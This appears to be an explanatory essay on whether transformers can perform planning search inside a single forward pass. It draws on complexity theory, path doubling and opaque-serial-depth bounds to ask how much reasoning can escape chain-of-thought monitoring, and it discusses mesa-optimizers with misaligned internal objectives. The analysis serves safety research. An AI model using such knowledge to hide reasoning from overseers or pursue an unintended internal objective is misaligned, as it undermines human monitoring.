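# Can a transformer run a planner's search inside one forward pass?

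## The forward pass, planning, and the question in dispute

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Nearly all of today's leading models are transformers, which perform a fixed number of sequential computing steps for each word they produce. The people who wrote the training text had no such limit. A chess player can think for twenty minutes before writing down a move, but the model predicts that move in the same small number of steps it uses for any other word.

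Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intended, have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some expect that a model trained hard enough on the writing of people who plan will come to contain a planner. Others answer that a planner's search cannot fit inside the single forward pass that produces the next word. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) described the worry behind this dispute, which it called mesa-optimization. A trained model might itself search for outputs that score well on an objective it represents internally, and that objective might differ from the one its developers intended.

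### How a transformer produces a token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and adds to it numbers that encode the token's position in the sequence. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the rest of the computation as a set of streams, one for each position in the text. Each of these residual streams is a list of numbers that passes up through a stack of layers. A small model has 12 layers and a large one has 96 or more. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

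A layer has two main parts. The first is attention, which brings in information from other positions. At position *i* the layer computes a query *q*ᵢ, and at every position *j* up to and including *i* it computes a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ, all of them lists of numbers. It then takes

weight αᵢⱼ = softmax over *j* ≤ *i* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

output at *i* = Σ αᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, summed over *j* ≤ *i*

where *d* is the length of the query and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. Positions whose keys match the query contribute most. Take the text "Fido is a". The word "a" by itself could precede almost any noun, and attention is what lets the network use "Fido" at that point and give "dog" a high probability. The second part, a small feedforward network, works on each position separately.

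Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. Designers block the other direction because the later tokens are the answers the network has to predict during training.

After the top layer, the network converts the last position's stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A program samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to these probabilities, and appends it to the text. The network then runs again for the next token. Each run, from input to prediction, is a forward pass.

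### Which way information can move

The computation can be drawn as a grid, with the positions of the text from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. Information in a cell can move only straight up or up and to the right, so it cannot reach a later position without also moving up a layer.

As a result, a model can use its most thoroughly processed material from earlier words only near the top, when few layers remain to process it further. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explains this in *information flow in transformers* by treating the layers as blocks of memory. Suppose a model has finished with "Fido" and "is" and now starts on "a". The results of its longest computations on the earlier words are already in memory, at the upper layers. But each layer at "a" can read only what the same layer stored at the earlier positions, so the lower layers can't use those results.

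This arrangement is useful mainly because it speeds up training. No layer depends on a higher layer at an earlier position, so the hardware can process all the positions of a finished text at once, layer by layer. Older recurrent networks had to process the text word by word even during training.

So a longer text gives a transformer more cells to work with but doesn't lengthen its chain of steps. A short web explainer, *opaque serial depth*, counts layers to compare ordinary attention with a design in which each layer can also read its own output at the position to its left. With *L* layers and *T* tokens, the longest path is about *L* steps with ordinary attention and about *L* + *T* with the other design. For a model with 96 layers and a text of 10,000 tokens, that is about 96 steps versus 10,096.

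Results from a transformer's upper layers can return to its lower layers only through the sampled token, which enters the next forward pass as input, and only if the token expresses them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning in a transformer has to pass through its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that the model writes as text and then reads back. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the residual stream it came from may hold thousands of numbers.

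### Serial and parallel work

A children's treasure hunt shows why the length of the chain matters even though the network does so much at each step. The hunt has ten clues, each giving the location of the next. A child who follows them makes ten trips, one after another. A hundred children working together still need ten trips in sequence, because nobody can set out for the fourth clue until somebody has read the third. The hunt has a serial depth of ten, meaning that ten steps must happen in sequence however many children take part.

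But four rounds of phone calls can replace the ten trips. This takes many children, one stationed with a telephone at every possible hiding place before the hunt begins. Each child reads the clue there and learns the place one step ahead. In each round, every child calls the child at the farthest place they know on their trail and asks for the farthest place that child knows. This doubles how many steps ahead each child knows, from one to two, four, eight and then sixteen.

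How much of a task must be done serially therefore depends on the best method for it, which may be very different from the obvious one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) accordingly defines the depth of a computation as the depth of the shallowest arrangement of simple operations, within a reasonable limit on size, that gives the same result. A transformer processes its positions, and the many numbers at each position, in parallel, and only the steps from layer to layer are serial. Shah calls this "wide but shallow", a phrase the explainer quotes.

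### Two ways to find the station

A planner is a process that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results and uses a criterion to pick one. Search is the part where it generates and evaluates candidates before choosing.

Suppose a woman wants to walk from her home to the station as quickly as possible. From home, one road leads to the bridge (2 minutes) and another to the church (4 minutes). From the church it is 3 minutes to the station. From the bridge she can walk directly to the station in 9 minutes, or to the market in 3 and then to the station in 5. A planner lists the three routes and adds up the minutes: 11 by the bridge alone, 10 by the bridge and the market, and 7 by the church. It picks the church, even though the bridge is the nearer first stop. Finding the fastest route this way takes look-ahead, which means computing the consequences of steps not yet taken.

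This is direct optimization, in the terms of Beren Millidge, in *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimisation*: the work of finding a good answer happens when the question comes up. Millidge's standard case is the tree search of game-playing programs, which unfold possible moves and replies afresh for each decision. The alternative is an amortized heuristic. Here a learner studies many problems together with their solutions and acquires a direct mapping from the one to the other. Studying is expensive, but each later answer costs very little. For a map *x* and a route *r*, the contrast looks like this:

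direct: choose the *r* that minimizes time(*r*, *x*), for the one map at hand

amortized: choose weights φ once, to minimize the average error of *f*_φ(*x*) over many solved maps; afterwards, answer every map with *f*_φ(*x*)

The crudest heuristic for the walk is the habit "to the station, go by the church". It gives the right answer in one step until the council closes the road between the church and the station. Direct optimization on the new map then gives the 10-minute market route, while the habit still leads to the church. A better heuristic, "take the road that points most nearly towards the goal", works in many towns that the learner has never seen, but fails at dead ends. Amortized heuristics are therefore broader than lookup tables, which makes them hard to tell from search by watching behaviour.

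The two also combine. Millidge points out that AlphaGo, the Go program, uses learned judgments both to suggest moves to its search and to estimate positions without playing them out. The walker could likewise use learned estimates of the time to the station from each place, such as 8 minutes from the bridge and 3 from the church. If these estimates are good, the walker only has to look one step ahead to choose the church, since that route takes 4 + 3 = 7 minutes and the route by the bridge takes 2 + 8 = 10.

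### The argument, and the objection from depth

Training scores a language model by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred. Imagine a story that lays out the map above and continues: "She had to catch the first train, so at the gate she turned towards the". The next word is "church". A network that gives "church" and "bridge" a probability of 0.5 each incurs a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). One that has somehow worked out the routes and gives "church" 0.9 incurs 0.11. From cases like this comes a general argument:

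1. Much of the text that models train on records the choices of agents, such as moves in games, steps in proofs, or what people say to get their way.
2. Training changes the network in whatever direction lowers the loss, and better prediction of these choices lowers it.
3. The choices come out of planning, so a network that simulates the planning can predict them better.
4. Training may therefore produce a network that contains a planner.

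The first two steps describe the data and the procedure. The third, that simulating planning gives better predictions, is less certain. Simulated planning easily beats blind guessing, but a heuristic tuned on an enormous number of journeys may do about as well. Writers also don't always plan, and when they act on habit there is no search to simulate. Millidge notes from the cognitive science literature that people act largely on habit in familiar tasks, and plan when a problem is new and they have the energy for it.

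The move from the third step to the fourth also depends on an unstated premise, that the network has room for the simulation and that training can find it. Room is a concern because finished text often leaves out the working. The story's writer may have spent five minutes over a map and written down only the word "church".

The depth objection is an argument against that premise. *Testing which LLM architectures can do hidden serial reasoning*, a post on an alignment forum, states that a transformer can take at most as many serial steps as it has layers before it must put its thinking into tokens. Millidge argues, while professing uncertainty, that a powerful internal optimizer is hard to build in a pass of fixed length without recurrence or branching. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite widely believed but unproven conjectures in complexity theory, which imply that shallow circuits cannot solve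 certain planning problems. A commenter on Millidge's post questioned the inference from architecture, replying that nobody really knows what structure a direct optimizer requires.

Even at full strength, the objection limits the length of a chain of steps but has little bearing on the number of candidates. Planning the walk to the station takes at most two additions per route, with all the routes worked out in parallel, and then two rounds of comparison. A network with 96 layers can easily do these four steps in sequence. A long game in which every move depends on the reply to the last could require a chain too long for one forward pass.

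When a plan is too long to compute in one pass, training still lowers the loss, and the result can take three forms, perhaps all in the same model. The network may learn shortcuts that predict planners well without planning. It may rely on written reasoning, since a model that writes "by the bridge and market 10 minutes, by the church 7" can add up one leg at a time and read back its own totals. This is mostly unavailable while a model learns to predict finished documents, because every input token then comes from the human author and the model's own output is not fed back in, so written reasoning helps only where the author wrote down the working. Or the network may run a search small enough to fit in one pass, a few steps deep and many candidates wide, using learned estimates in place of the branches it has no room to follow.

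Which of these happens is a matter of fact, and it depends partly on how many serial steps a planning problem needs under the best parallel method and how many a real model has between two tokens. If the problem needs more steps than the model has, no amount of training will fit an exact search into a single pass, and correct answers must have another source. If the search does fit, training may still produce only a heuristic that does equally well on the training text. Closing the church road is the obvious test, though a broad enough heuristic can still give correct answers when many roads are closed. Stronger evidence would come from checking whether the network's activations at "towards the" encode the minutes for both routes, and whether changing the stored figure for one route changes the next word.

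The internals of large models are harder to trace, but researchers can forbid written reasoning and measure how far performance falls. Whether a network develops an internal planner also depends on how much planning would improve its predictions during training. If only a small share of ordinary text depends on choices that heuristics predict badly, the pressure to develop a planner is weak, even in a network with ample capacity for one.

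## What complexity theory says a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists studied how many serial steps a problem needs long before transformers existed. Their standard model of a computation is the circuit, a network of simple operations, called gates, whose results pass forward along wires and never loop back. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth, or serial depth, is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

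Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one for every input length *n*, and ask how size and depth grow with *n*. They normally limit the size to a polynomial such as *n*² or *n*³. Without that limit, depth would matter little because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a lookup table with the right answer for every possible input can replace any computation. For 100 yes-or-no inputs, the table would have 2^100 rows, or about 10^30.

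### The scale from TC0 to P

The class TC0 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of threshold gates can solve at constant depth, however long the input. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1, so a single gate can compute the majority vote of a thousand inputs. Constant-depth threshold circuits can also add a long list of numbers, multiply, and find the largest item in a list. With only AND, OR and NOT gates, the class shrinks to AC0, which provably does not contain majority.

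NC1 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take two inputs each and whose depth grows in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. Doubling the input therefore adds a fixed number of levels. Typical problems in NC1 are evaluating a formula such as "(true and false) or not (false or true)", with no fixed limit on how deeply the brackets are nested, and tracking the positions of five cups through a long series of shuffles.

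P contains every problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, with no limit on depth. One such problem is deciding whether a fact follows from a list of rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Applying one rule may require the conclusion of another, which may in turn depend on a third, and nobody knows a general way to reduce the number of sequential steps.

Everything in TC0 is in NC1, and everything in NC1 is in P. Most researchers believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved even that TC0 and P differ.

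### Why a forward pass falls in TC0

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. Their main assumption is limited precision, meaning that for a prompt of *n* tokens, each position can hold at most *c* · log *n* bits, where *c* is a constant. That is enough to point to a few other positions but too little to store the whole prompt in one position.

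The proof turns the transformer into a circuit, piece by piece. For a prompt of *n* = 1,024 tokens, log₂ *n* is 10. If each position holds 20 bits, those bits have 2^20 = *n*² possible settings. A table of polynomial size can therefore compute any function of them, and the table is a circuit only three gates deep. Comparing a query with a key, weighting a value and running the feedforward network are all functions of one or a few 20-bit values, so each can be replaced by a table, regardless of the arithmetic involved.

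That leaves attention's sums over all *n* positions, which threshold gates can carry out in some constant depth *D*. One layer needs three tables and two sums (the softmax has to divide by a total), which makes 9 + 2*D* levels. The whole transformer, with *d* layers, becomes

circuit depth = 3 + (9 + 2*D*) · *d*

and *n* does not appear in the formula, so the depth is constant, as TC0 requires.

The theorem also shows that the circuits are uniform, meaning that one program with only logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for any input length. Without uniformity, a family of circuits could have an arbitrary answer built in for each length, and so could "solve" some problems that no algorithm can.

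*Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the TC0 bound to levels of precision far beyond anything practical. Lower precision makes the bound tighter. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), Svete, Merrill and colleagues proved that transformers whose precision stays constant as the text grows can solve only problems in AC0. By this result, a model with 16-bit numbers cannot take a majority vote of unlimited size, although it can easily do so for a hundred votes. The classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and a real model can be far from that limit.

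How much the theorem limits a real model depends on the constants. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, stores 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each at every position, or 65,536 bits. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, log *n* is 12, so fitting those bits into *c* log *n* would require a *c* of about 5,461, and the proof's lookup tables would need at least 2^65,536 rows. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* notes that its negative results hold for large enough *n* and for exact solutions, and that a model may solve the same problems easily when *n* is small. The theorem also covers only a single pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that reads back its own output.

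### Path doubling

The simplest planning question is whether any path on a road map leads from a given start to a given destination. Researchers commonly conjecture that TC0 circuits cannot answer this question in general, and *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses that conjecture as evidence of what transformers can't do without written reasoning.

If the depth may grow with log *n*, the problem becomes solvable. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed how, with a method that extends the phone calls of the treasure hunt to maps with forks. Let B*ᵣ*(*i*, *j*) be true if some route of at most 2^*r* steps leads from place *i* to place *j*. The network starts from the roads and repeats two operations:

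B₀(*i*, *j*): a road leads from *i* to *j*, or *i* = *j*

C*ᵣ*₊₁(*i*, *k*, *j*): B*ᵣ*(*i*, *k*) and B*ᵣ*(*k*, *j*) are both true

B*ᵣ*₊₁(*i*, *j*): C*ᵣ*₊₁(*i*, *k*, *j*) is true for at least one *k*

Suppose the only route from home to the station has 20 steps. The network starts with roads that each cover one step, and each round doubles the longest stretch it has recorded, so after four rounds it has recorded stretches of up to 16 steps. These include the stretch from home to the sixteenth stop and the stretch from there to the station. The fifth round joins the two, so the network needs five rounds rather than 20. Ten rounds would cover a route of 1,000 steps.

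Each round takes two layers, one for C and one for B, and the construction uses 18 more to set up the tables and read out the answer. A 32-layer transformer can therefore run seven rounds, enough for any map of up to 128 places. With 80 layers, the limit rises to 2.1 billion places.

These figures cover only the number of layers. The method also needs a lot of width, because it uses a separate blank position for every triple (*i*, *k*, *j*), or *n*³ positions in total. A map of 128 places would take 2,097,152 positions and a map of 2.1 billion places about 10^28, both more than the number of spare tokens in real prompts.

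*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to clusters of machines that have small memories and exchange messages in rounds. For sparse graphs, every known method in that setting takes about log *n* rounds, and researchers conjecture that no faster method exists.

Some evidence suggests that trained transformers also follow this pattern. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers to track five objects through sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles, and measured the longest sequence each model could handle with at least 95% accuracy. Adding about 4.8 layers doubled that length. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven shuffles. The experiment covers one task, and the fits use the best run at each size, but the difference between adding depth and adding width is very large.

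### What blank tokens add

Padding tokens, the blanks in the path construction, give a network more positions to compute in without adding layers. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that a fixed-depth transformer with constant precision can compute only some of the functions in AC0 without padding, but all of them with polynomially many padding tokens.

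Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomial padding can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Their proof expresses each problem as a logical formula over positions in the text. If the formula has three variables, a text of *n* tokens allows *n*³ ways to assign positions to them, and each assignment gets its own blank padding token. The transformer checks all the assignments in parallel, using one layer for each level of nesting in the formula.

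So padding can let a model compute everything in TC0, but nothing outside it. The extra positions add no depth to a threshold circuit. Even with two-input gates, doubling the number of positions adds only one level to each sum. Svete and colleagues showed that making a padded transformer wider, or its numbers more precise than log *n* bits, doesn't take it beyond TC0 either.

Running more layers lets a transformer solve more problems. A looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token, can solve problems outside TC0 (under standard conjectures) once the number of repetitions grows with log *n*. If the repetitions grow as a power of log *n*, it can solve every problem in NC, the class of problems with fast parallel solutions. It still could not solve the rule-chaining problem from P unless NC equals P, meaning that every polynomial-time problem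 has a fast parallel solution.

### Where planning problems fall

Planning problems occur throughout this scale, and some lie well beyond P. In the table, a problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it, so it is as hard as any of them. The last column gives the status of the claim that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision solves the problem exactly at every size.

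| Planning problem | Complete for | Status of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does a route exist on a map of two-way streets? | L (logarithmic memory) | Conjecture |
| Does a route exist when streets are one-way? | NL (logarithmic memory, with lucky guesses) | Conjecture |
| What is the best policy when actions have chance outcomes? | P | Conjecture |
| Does a STRIPS plan exist? | PSPACE (polynomial memory) | Theorem |
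| Who wins from this position in chess on an *n*-by-*n* board? | EXP (exponential time) | Theorem |

Finding the quickest walk to the station is near the top of the table. Doubling also works for this problem if we store travel times in minutes instead of yes-or-no answers. The best time from *i* to *j* is the minimum, over all midpoints *k*, of the best time from *i* to *k* plus the best time from *k* to *j*.

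Chance makes planning harder. In a Markov decision process an action leads to the next state only with some probability, and the planner wants a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that computing the best policy is complete for P, whereas the version without chance has a very fast parallel solution. Suppose that ships sometimes hold up the bridge on the way to the station, and let V*ₜ*(*s*) be the best achievable chance of catching the train from place *s* with *t* minutes left. Then

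V*ₜ*(*s*) = the maximum, over actions *a*, of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · V*ₜ*₋₁(*s*′), summed over next places *s*′

and the usual method works backwards one minute at a time. Doubling breaks down here because the first half of the journey has no best course of its own. Whether the bridge is worth the risk depends on how good every possible midpoint would be, and a table of pairs can't hold that. Completeness for P is strong evidence that no cleverer summary exists, but it is only evidence.

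A short horizon is still easy. Planning three or four minutes ahead takes three or four rounds of averaging and comparing, with all the places handled in parallel. Difficulty also depends on the type of policy and on how the problem represents its states. In their *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues found variants ranging from highly parallelizable to requiring exponential space.

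STRIPS, a classic format in AI planning, lists facts that may be true or false and actions that change them. Thirty facts allow about a billion states, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) recounts Bylander's 1994 proof that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. The graph of states can be too large to write down, but a divide-and-conquer search, which is path doubling run serially, needs little memory. It tries a midpoint state, solves the first half, then reuses the same memory for the second half.

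Chess is further up still. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the generalized game is complete for EXP.

The limits in the last two rows need no conjecture because the TC0 families are uniform. A program with logarithmic memory can simulate any uniform TC0 family, and a theorem from the 1960s shows that polynomial memory solves strictly more problems than logarithmic memory. Exponential time also solves strictly more problems than polynomial time. *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1994) shows that a practical task, routing jobs through a network of queues, is EXP-complete and therefore provably intractable. The limits in the top three rows depend on TC0 being smaller than L, NL and P respectively, and nobody has proved any of these.

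Checking a plan is easier than finding one, but a transformer may not learn even to check plans in general. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) identifies domains where transformers can learn to check plans of any length, including those where actions never make a true fact false. It also constructs STRIPS domains where transformers can't learn this, because the checker has to find the last action that affected a given fact.

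### A game tree four moves deep

The planning problems in the table become hard as they grow. A small game search has a different bottleneck, the number of positions. If each player has 30 legal moves per turn, looking four turns ahead (two per player) leads to 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 final positions.

Searching four moves ahead takes a short chain of steps. The network has to play the moves forward, evaluate the final positions, and then work back through the four moves, choosing the best move for each side in turn. Finding the best of 30 values by comparing pairs takes five rounds, so working back through all four moves takes 20 rounds.

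A network that runs this search in parallel has to handle 810,000 board positions at once. Storing a 16-bit score for each takes about 13 million bits. Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 bits at each token, so the scores alone would fill the space at nearly 200 tokens, leaving no room there for the boards.

Game programs reduce the number of positions by pruning, or skipping branches that can't change the result. With the best possible move order, pruning leaves 1,799 of the 810,000 positions. But pruning is mostly serial, because the program has to finish one branch before it can determine whether to skip the next. A learned heuristic that picks three good moves per turn leaves only 81 positions and doesn't add this wait.

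Looking further ahead makes the imbalance worse. Searching forty turns ahead takes 200 rounds of comparison, which is too many for most models, but it produces about 10^59 final positions. When every choice leads to new states like this, a model runs out of width much sooner than depth. Depth becomes the main obstacle when a long plan keeps passing through a modest number of states, as on a street map.

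### The bound that needs no conjecture

Some work avoids the unproved conjectures by studying a narrower task, function composition. The question "Who taught Anna's mother?" composes two functions, because answering it means looking up Anna's mother and then that woman's teacher. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) treats a single layer as a conversation between three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows who everyone's teacher is, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier one short message. Faye doesn't know whose teacher Xavier needs, so she would have to send nearly her whole table, about *n* log *n* bits for *n* people.

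Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this to many layers. Their task chains *L* lookups, each of which uses the result of the one before:

*i*₁ = *f*₁(*w*₁), *i*₂ = *f*₂(*w*₂, *i*₁), …, *i*_L = *f*_L(*w*_L, *i*_L₋₁)

They proved that a transformer with *L* layers, in which each position reads only earlier ones, must fail at this whenever

*H* · *d* · *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

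where *H* is the number of attention heads (the parallel copies of attention in a layer), *d* the dimension of each head, *p* the number of bits per number and *n* the length of the prompt. With *L* + 1 layers, a very small network succeeds.

The proof puts the largest table, which the network uses last, at the start of the prompt. Positions there can't receive anything from later ones, so what they compute can't depend on which entry matters. Chen and colleagues showed that many different tables would lead to identical messages, although the right answers differ. Without this one-way restriction, about log *L* layers are enough. Blank tokens can make up for the restriction. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves that an ordinary transformer with *ℓ* layers can reproduce an unrestricted one of the same depth if *ℓn* blanks follow the prompt.

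As a limit on existing models, the bound is empty. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16 bits per number:

*H* · *d* · *p* = 32 × 128 × 16 = 65,536 = 2^16

one layer: 2^16 ≤ *n*^(1/16), which requires *n* ≥ 2^256, or about 10^77 tokens

two layers: 2^16 ≤ *n*^(1/256), which requires *n* ≥ 2^4096

With the real model's 32 layers, the exponent itself is astronomical. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated the threshold for three models and concluded that the bound cannot constrain them at any physically possible prompt length.

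The older bound for one layer is much tighter. It is of order *n* log *n*, according to *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026). If the hidden constant is close to one, a single layer of this size would fail on tables of just over 5,000 entries. However, all leading language models have more than one layer, and according to *Indexing* (2026), no such bound exists yet for several layers with unlimited precision.

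### One circuit, many candidates

The number of weights required is another argument against search in a forward pass. Each layer applies its weights once at each token position, so it can't send 30 different inputs through the same weights there. To judge 30 candidate moves in parallel at one token position, a network therefore needs 30 copies of the circuit that judges a move. If the circuit has a million weights, 30 copies have 30 million, which fits in a model with 8 billion weights. Judging the 810,000 final positions of the game tree this way would take 810 billion. Training would also have to develop every copy separately, so a model is unlikely to learn this design.

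A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so thirty positions can evaluate thirty candidates with a single copy of the circuit. The last position can then use attention to select the best one. The padding theorem is a precise version of this argument, in which each blank token is assigned its own combination of values.

How much the reply helps depends on the text. The network can evaluate a route at a given position only if the map has already appeared, and it can use the right criterion only if the text so far has made clear what the walker wants. In the story of the woman at the gate, the map comes first, and a dozen or so words separate it from the word to predict. The network could evaluate one route at each of those words, but it also has to predict the next word at each of them, and it would need some scheme for assigning routes to words. The scheme is obvious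 if the text states the goal and then lists the routes one by one. If the goal comes last, just before the answer, hardly any positions remain for evaluating the routes.

### Worst cases and ordinary text

When theorists prove that no fixed-depth network solves a problem, they prove that every such network fails on at least one input of some length, though the failures could be very rare. A heuristic that handles 99 maps in 100 doesn't count as a solution, but it may predict text about maps extremely well. The bound for a single layer covers average performance, but the average is over random tables, which are the hardest kind to summarize. Streets and family trees have regularities, so a network can store them in far less space than random tables.

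Chess in real game records is always played on an 8-by-8 board, so the theorem about *n*-by-*n* boards does not directly apply to it.

The people who wrote the text don't solve the worst cases either. A model of their choices has to match what they did, including their mistakes, and habitual choices may be easy to match even in a game that is intractable in general. But someone who thinks for 20 minutes may follow a long and peculiar chain of thought to a move that no shortcut would have picked, and reproducing that exact move could take more serial steps than finding a good one.

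The positive results, path doubling and the padding constructions, prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training on ordinary text would find them.

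## How much serial depth real models have

A working model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum text length, so we can count how many steps it can run in a row between two tokens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in current frontier models at probably around 100. But a layer isn't a precise unit of depth. Normalization, which rescales the numbers in a stream, might count as a layer of its own, and attention might count for more than a single multiplication by a table of weights because it performs several operations in a row.

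### Counting elementary steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid these questions by breaking the whole network down into a circuit in which each gate does one simple thing. Every wire carries one number at a fixed precision. They permit two kinds of gate:

- an operation on two numbers for which grouping doesn't matter in a longer list, such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger
- a function of one number made up of smooth pieces, such as an exponential, or the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone

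For a network *f* with *S* weights, they define

Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all circuits of size polynomial in *S* that compute *f*, of the length of the longest path

where the limit on size excludes giant lookup tables.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path the computation can take through the circuit without passing through a readable point, which is a point where a person could understand what the computation has produced. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens. Such a model therefore has the opaque serial depth of one forward pass, even if it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

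Nobody knows a practical way to find the minimum depth for a real network, because that would mean comparing all the circuits that compute the same function. But the depth of any one of those circuits is an upper bound, and the network's own code describes one. If the bound is 5,000, the forward pass cannot do a computation that needs 6,000 sequential steps. The bound doesn't show that the network needs all 5,000 steps, or that it uses them for anything like reasoning.

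Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

| Stage | Multiply by weights | Add up the products | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 (only one input) | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. Adding four products takes two steps because the circuit first adds them in pairs and then adds the two results. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would take ten steps, and the total would rise only to 25.

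### Thousands of steps, dozens of lookups

The same method gives bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, at the longest text each model accepts. The last column divides the bound by the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Steps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
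| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

Nearly all of the 11,662 steps in the chain are arithmetic that the design fixes in advance. In the 1B model, most layers let each position attend to only 512 tokens, and one of these layers takes 169 steps. Of those, 124 are rounds of adding up long lists of numbers in pairs. For example, multiplying by a weight matrix ends in a sum of 1,152 products, which takes 11 rounds. The other 45 steps are multiplications, rescalings and similar operations. Training sets the weights but can't change the order of operations, so the network can't use those 11 rounds of addition to compare 11 routes one after another.

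It's more useful to count the operations in a plan. Reading a fact from elsewhere in the text, like the next clue in the treasure hunt, takes one use of attention. Each layer uses attention once, so the 27B model can make at most 62 such lookups in sequence, each taking about 188 elementary steps. If depth were the only limit, 62 layers would be enough for 22 rounds of path doubling, which would cover a route of about four million steps.

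Counting elementary steps can also underestimate what a layer can do. Attention can pick out the highest of 30 scores in a single layer if it puts nearly all its weight on one position, so the 20 rounds of comparison for a game tree four moves deep might take only about four layers.

### How depth grows with the design

Let *L* be the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the number of values in each stream. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive these growth rates, where O(…) means "at most proportional to":

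ordinary transformer: O(*L* (log *T* + log *D*))

recurrent network: O((*L* + *T*) log *D*)

Each transformer layer adds up contributions from up to *T* positions, which takes log *T* rounds, and its other sums are over roughly *D* numbers. In a recurrent network, the longest path runs through all the tokens as well as the layers, so it has *L* + *T* steps, each taking about log *D* rounds.

With 100 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of a million tokens, the first expression is 100 × (20 + 12) = 3,200 and the second is about 12 million, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the text's length adds 100 to the first and doubles the second.

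### What counts as readable

All of these figures depend on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to judgment. They suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a given point, or whether training shaped that point to imitate human writing. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into rules that a developer can apply before training a model. Under their rules, an output counts as a readable bottleneck if

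- pre-training on material that people can understand, such as text, code or images, taught the model to produce it
- it can take only the values that pre-training gave a meaning, apart from a few special markers
- no later change makes the model treat it as another kind of data, such as a code for its internal states
- training never sends corrections back through it, as if a token were a number to adjust

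They also replace the list of permitted gates with any function of two 32-bit numbers, and they limit the circuit to at most 10^26 gates.

These rules are strict about architecture but don't require the text to make sense. If reinforcement learning turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable because the model draws them from the vocabulary it learned from people. So a low figure means that long reasoning has to pass through text, but people may not be able to follow it.

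The more powerful gates lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. One gate can now multiply two numbers by their weights, add them and apply the ReLU. Two 16-bit numbers can share a wire, and normalization can run alongside the multiplication that follows it. The model hasn't changed, so a depth figure means little without the method used to calculate it. Figures for two models are comparable only if they come from the same method, applied with the same care.

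For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17)

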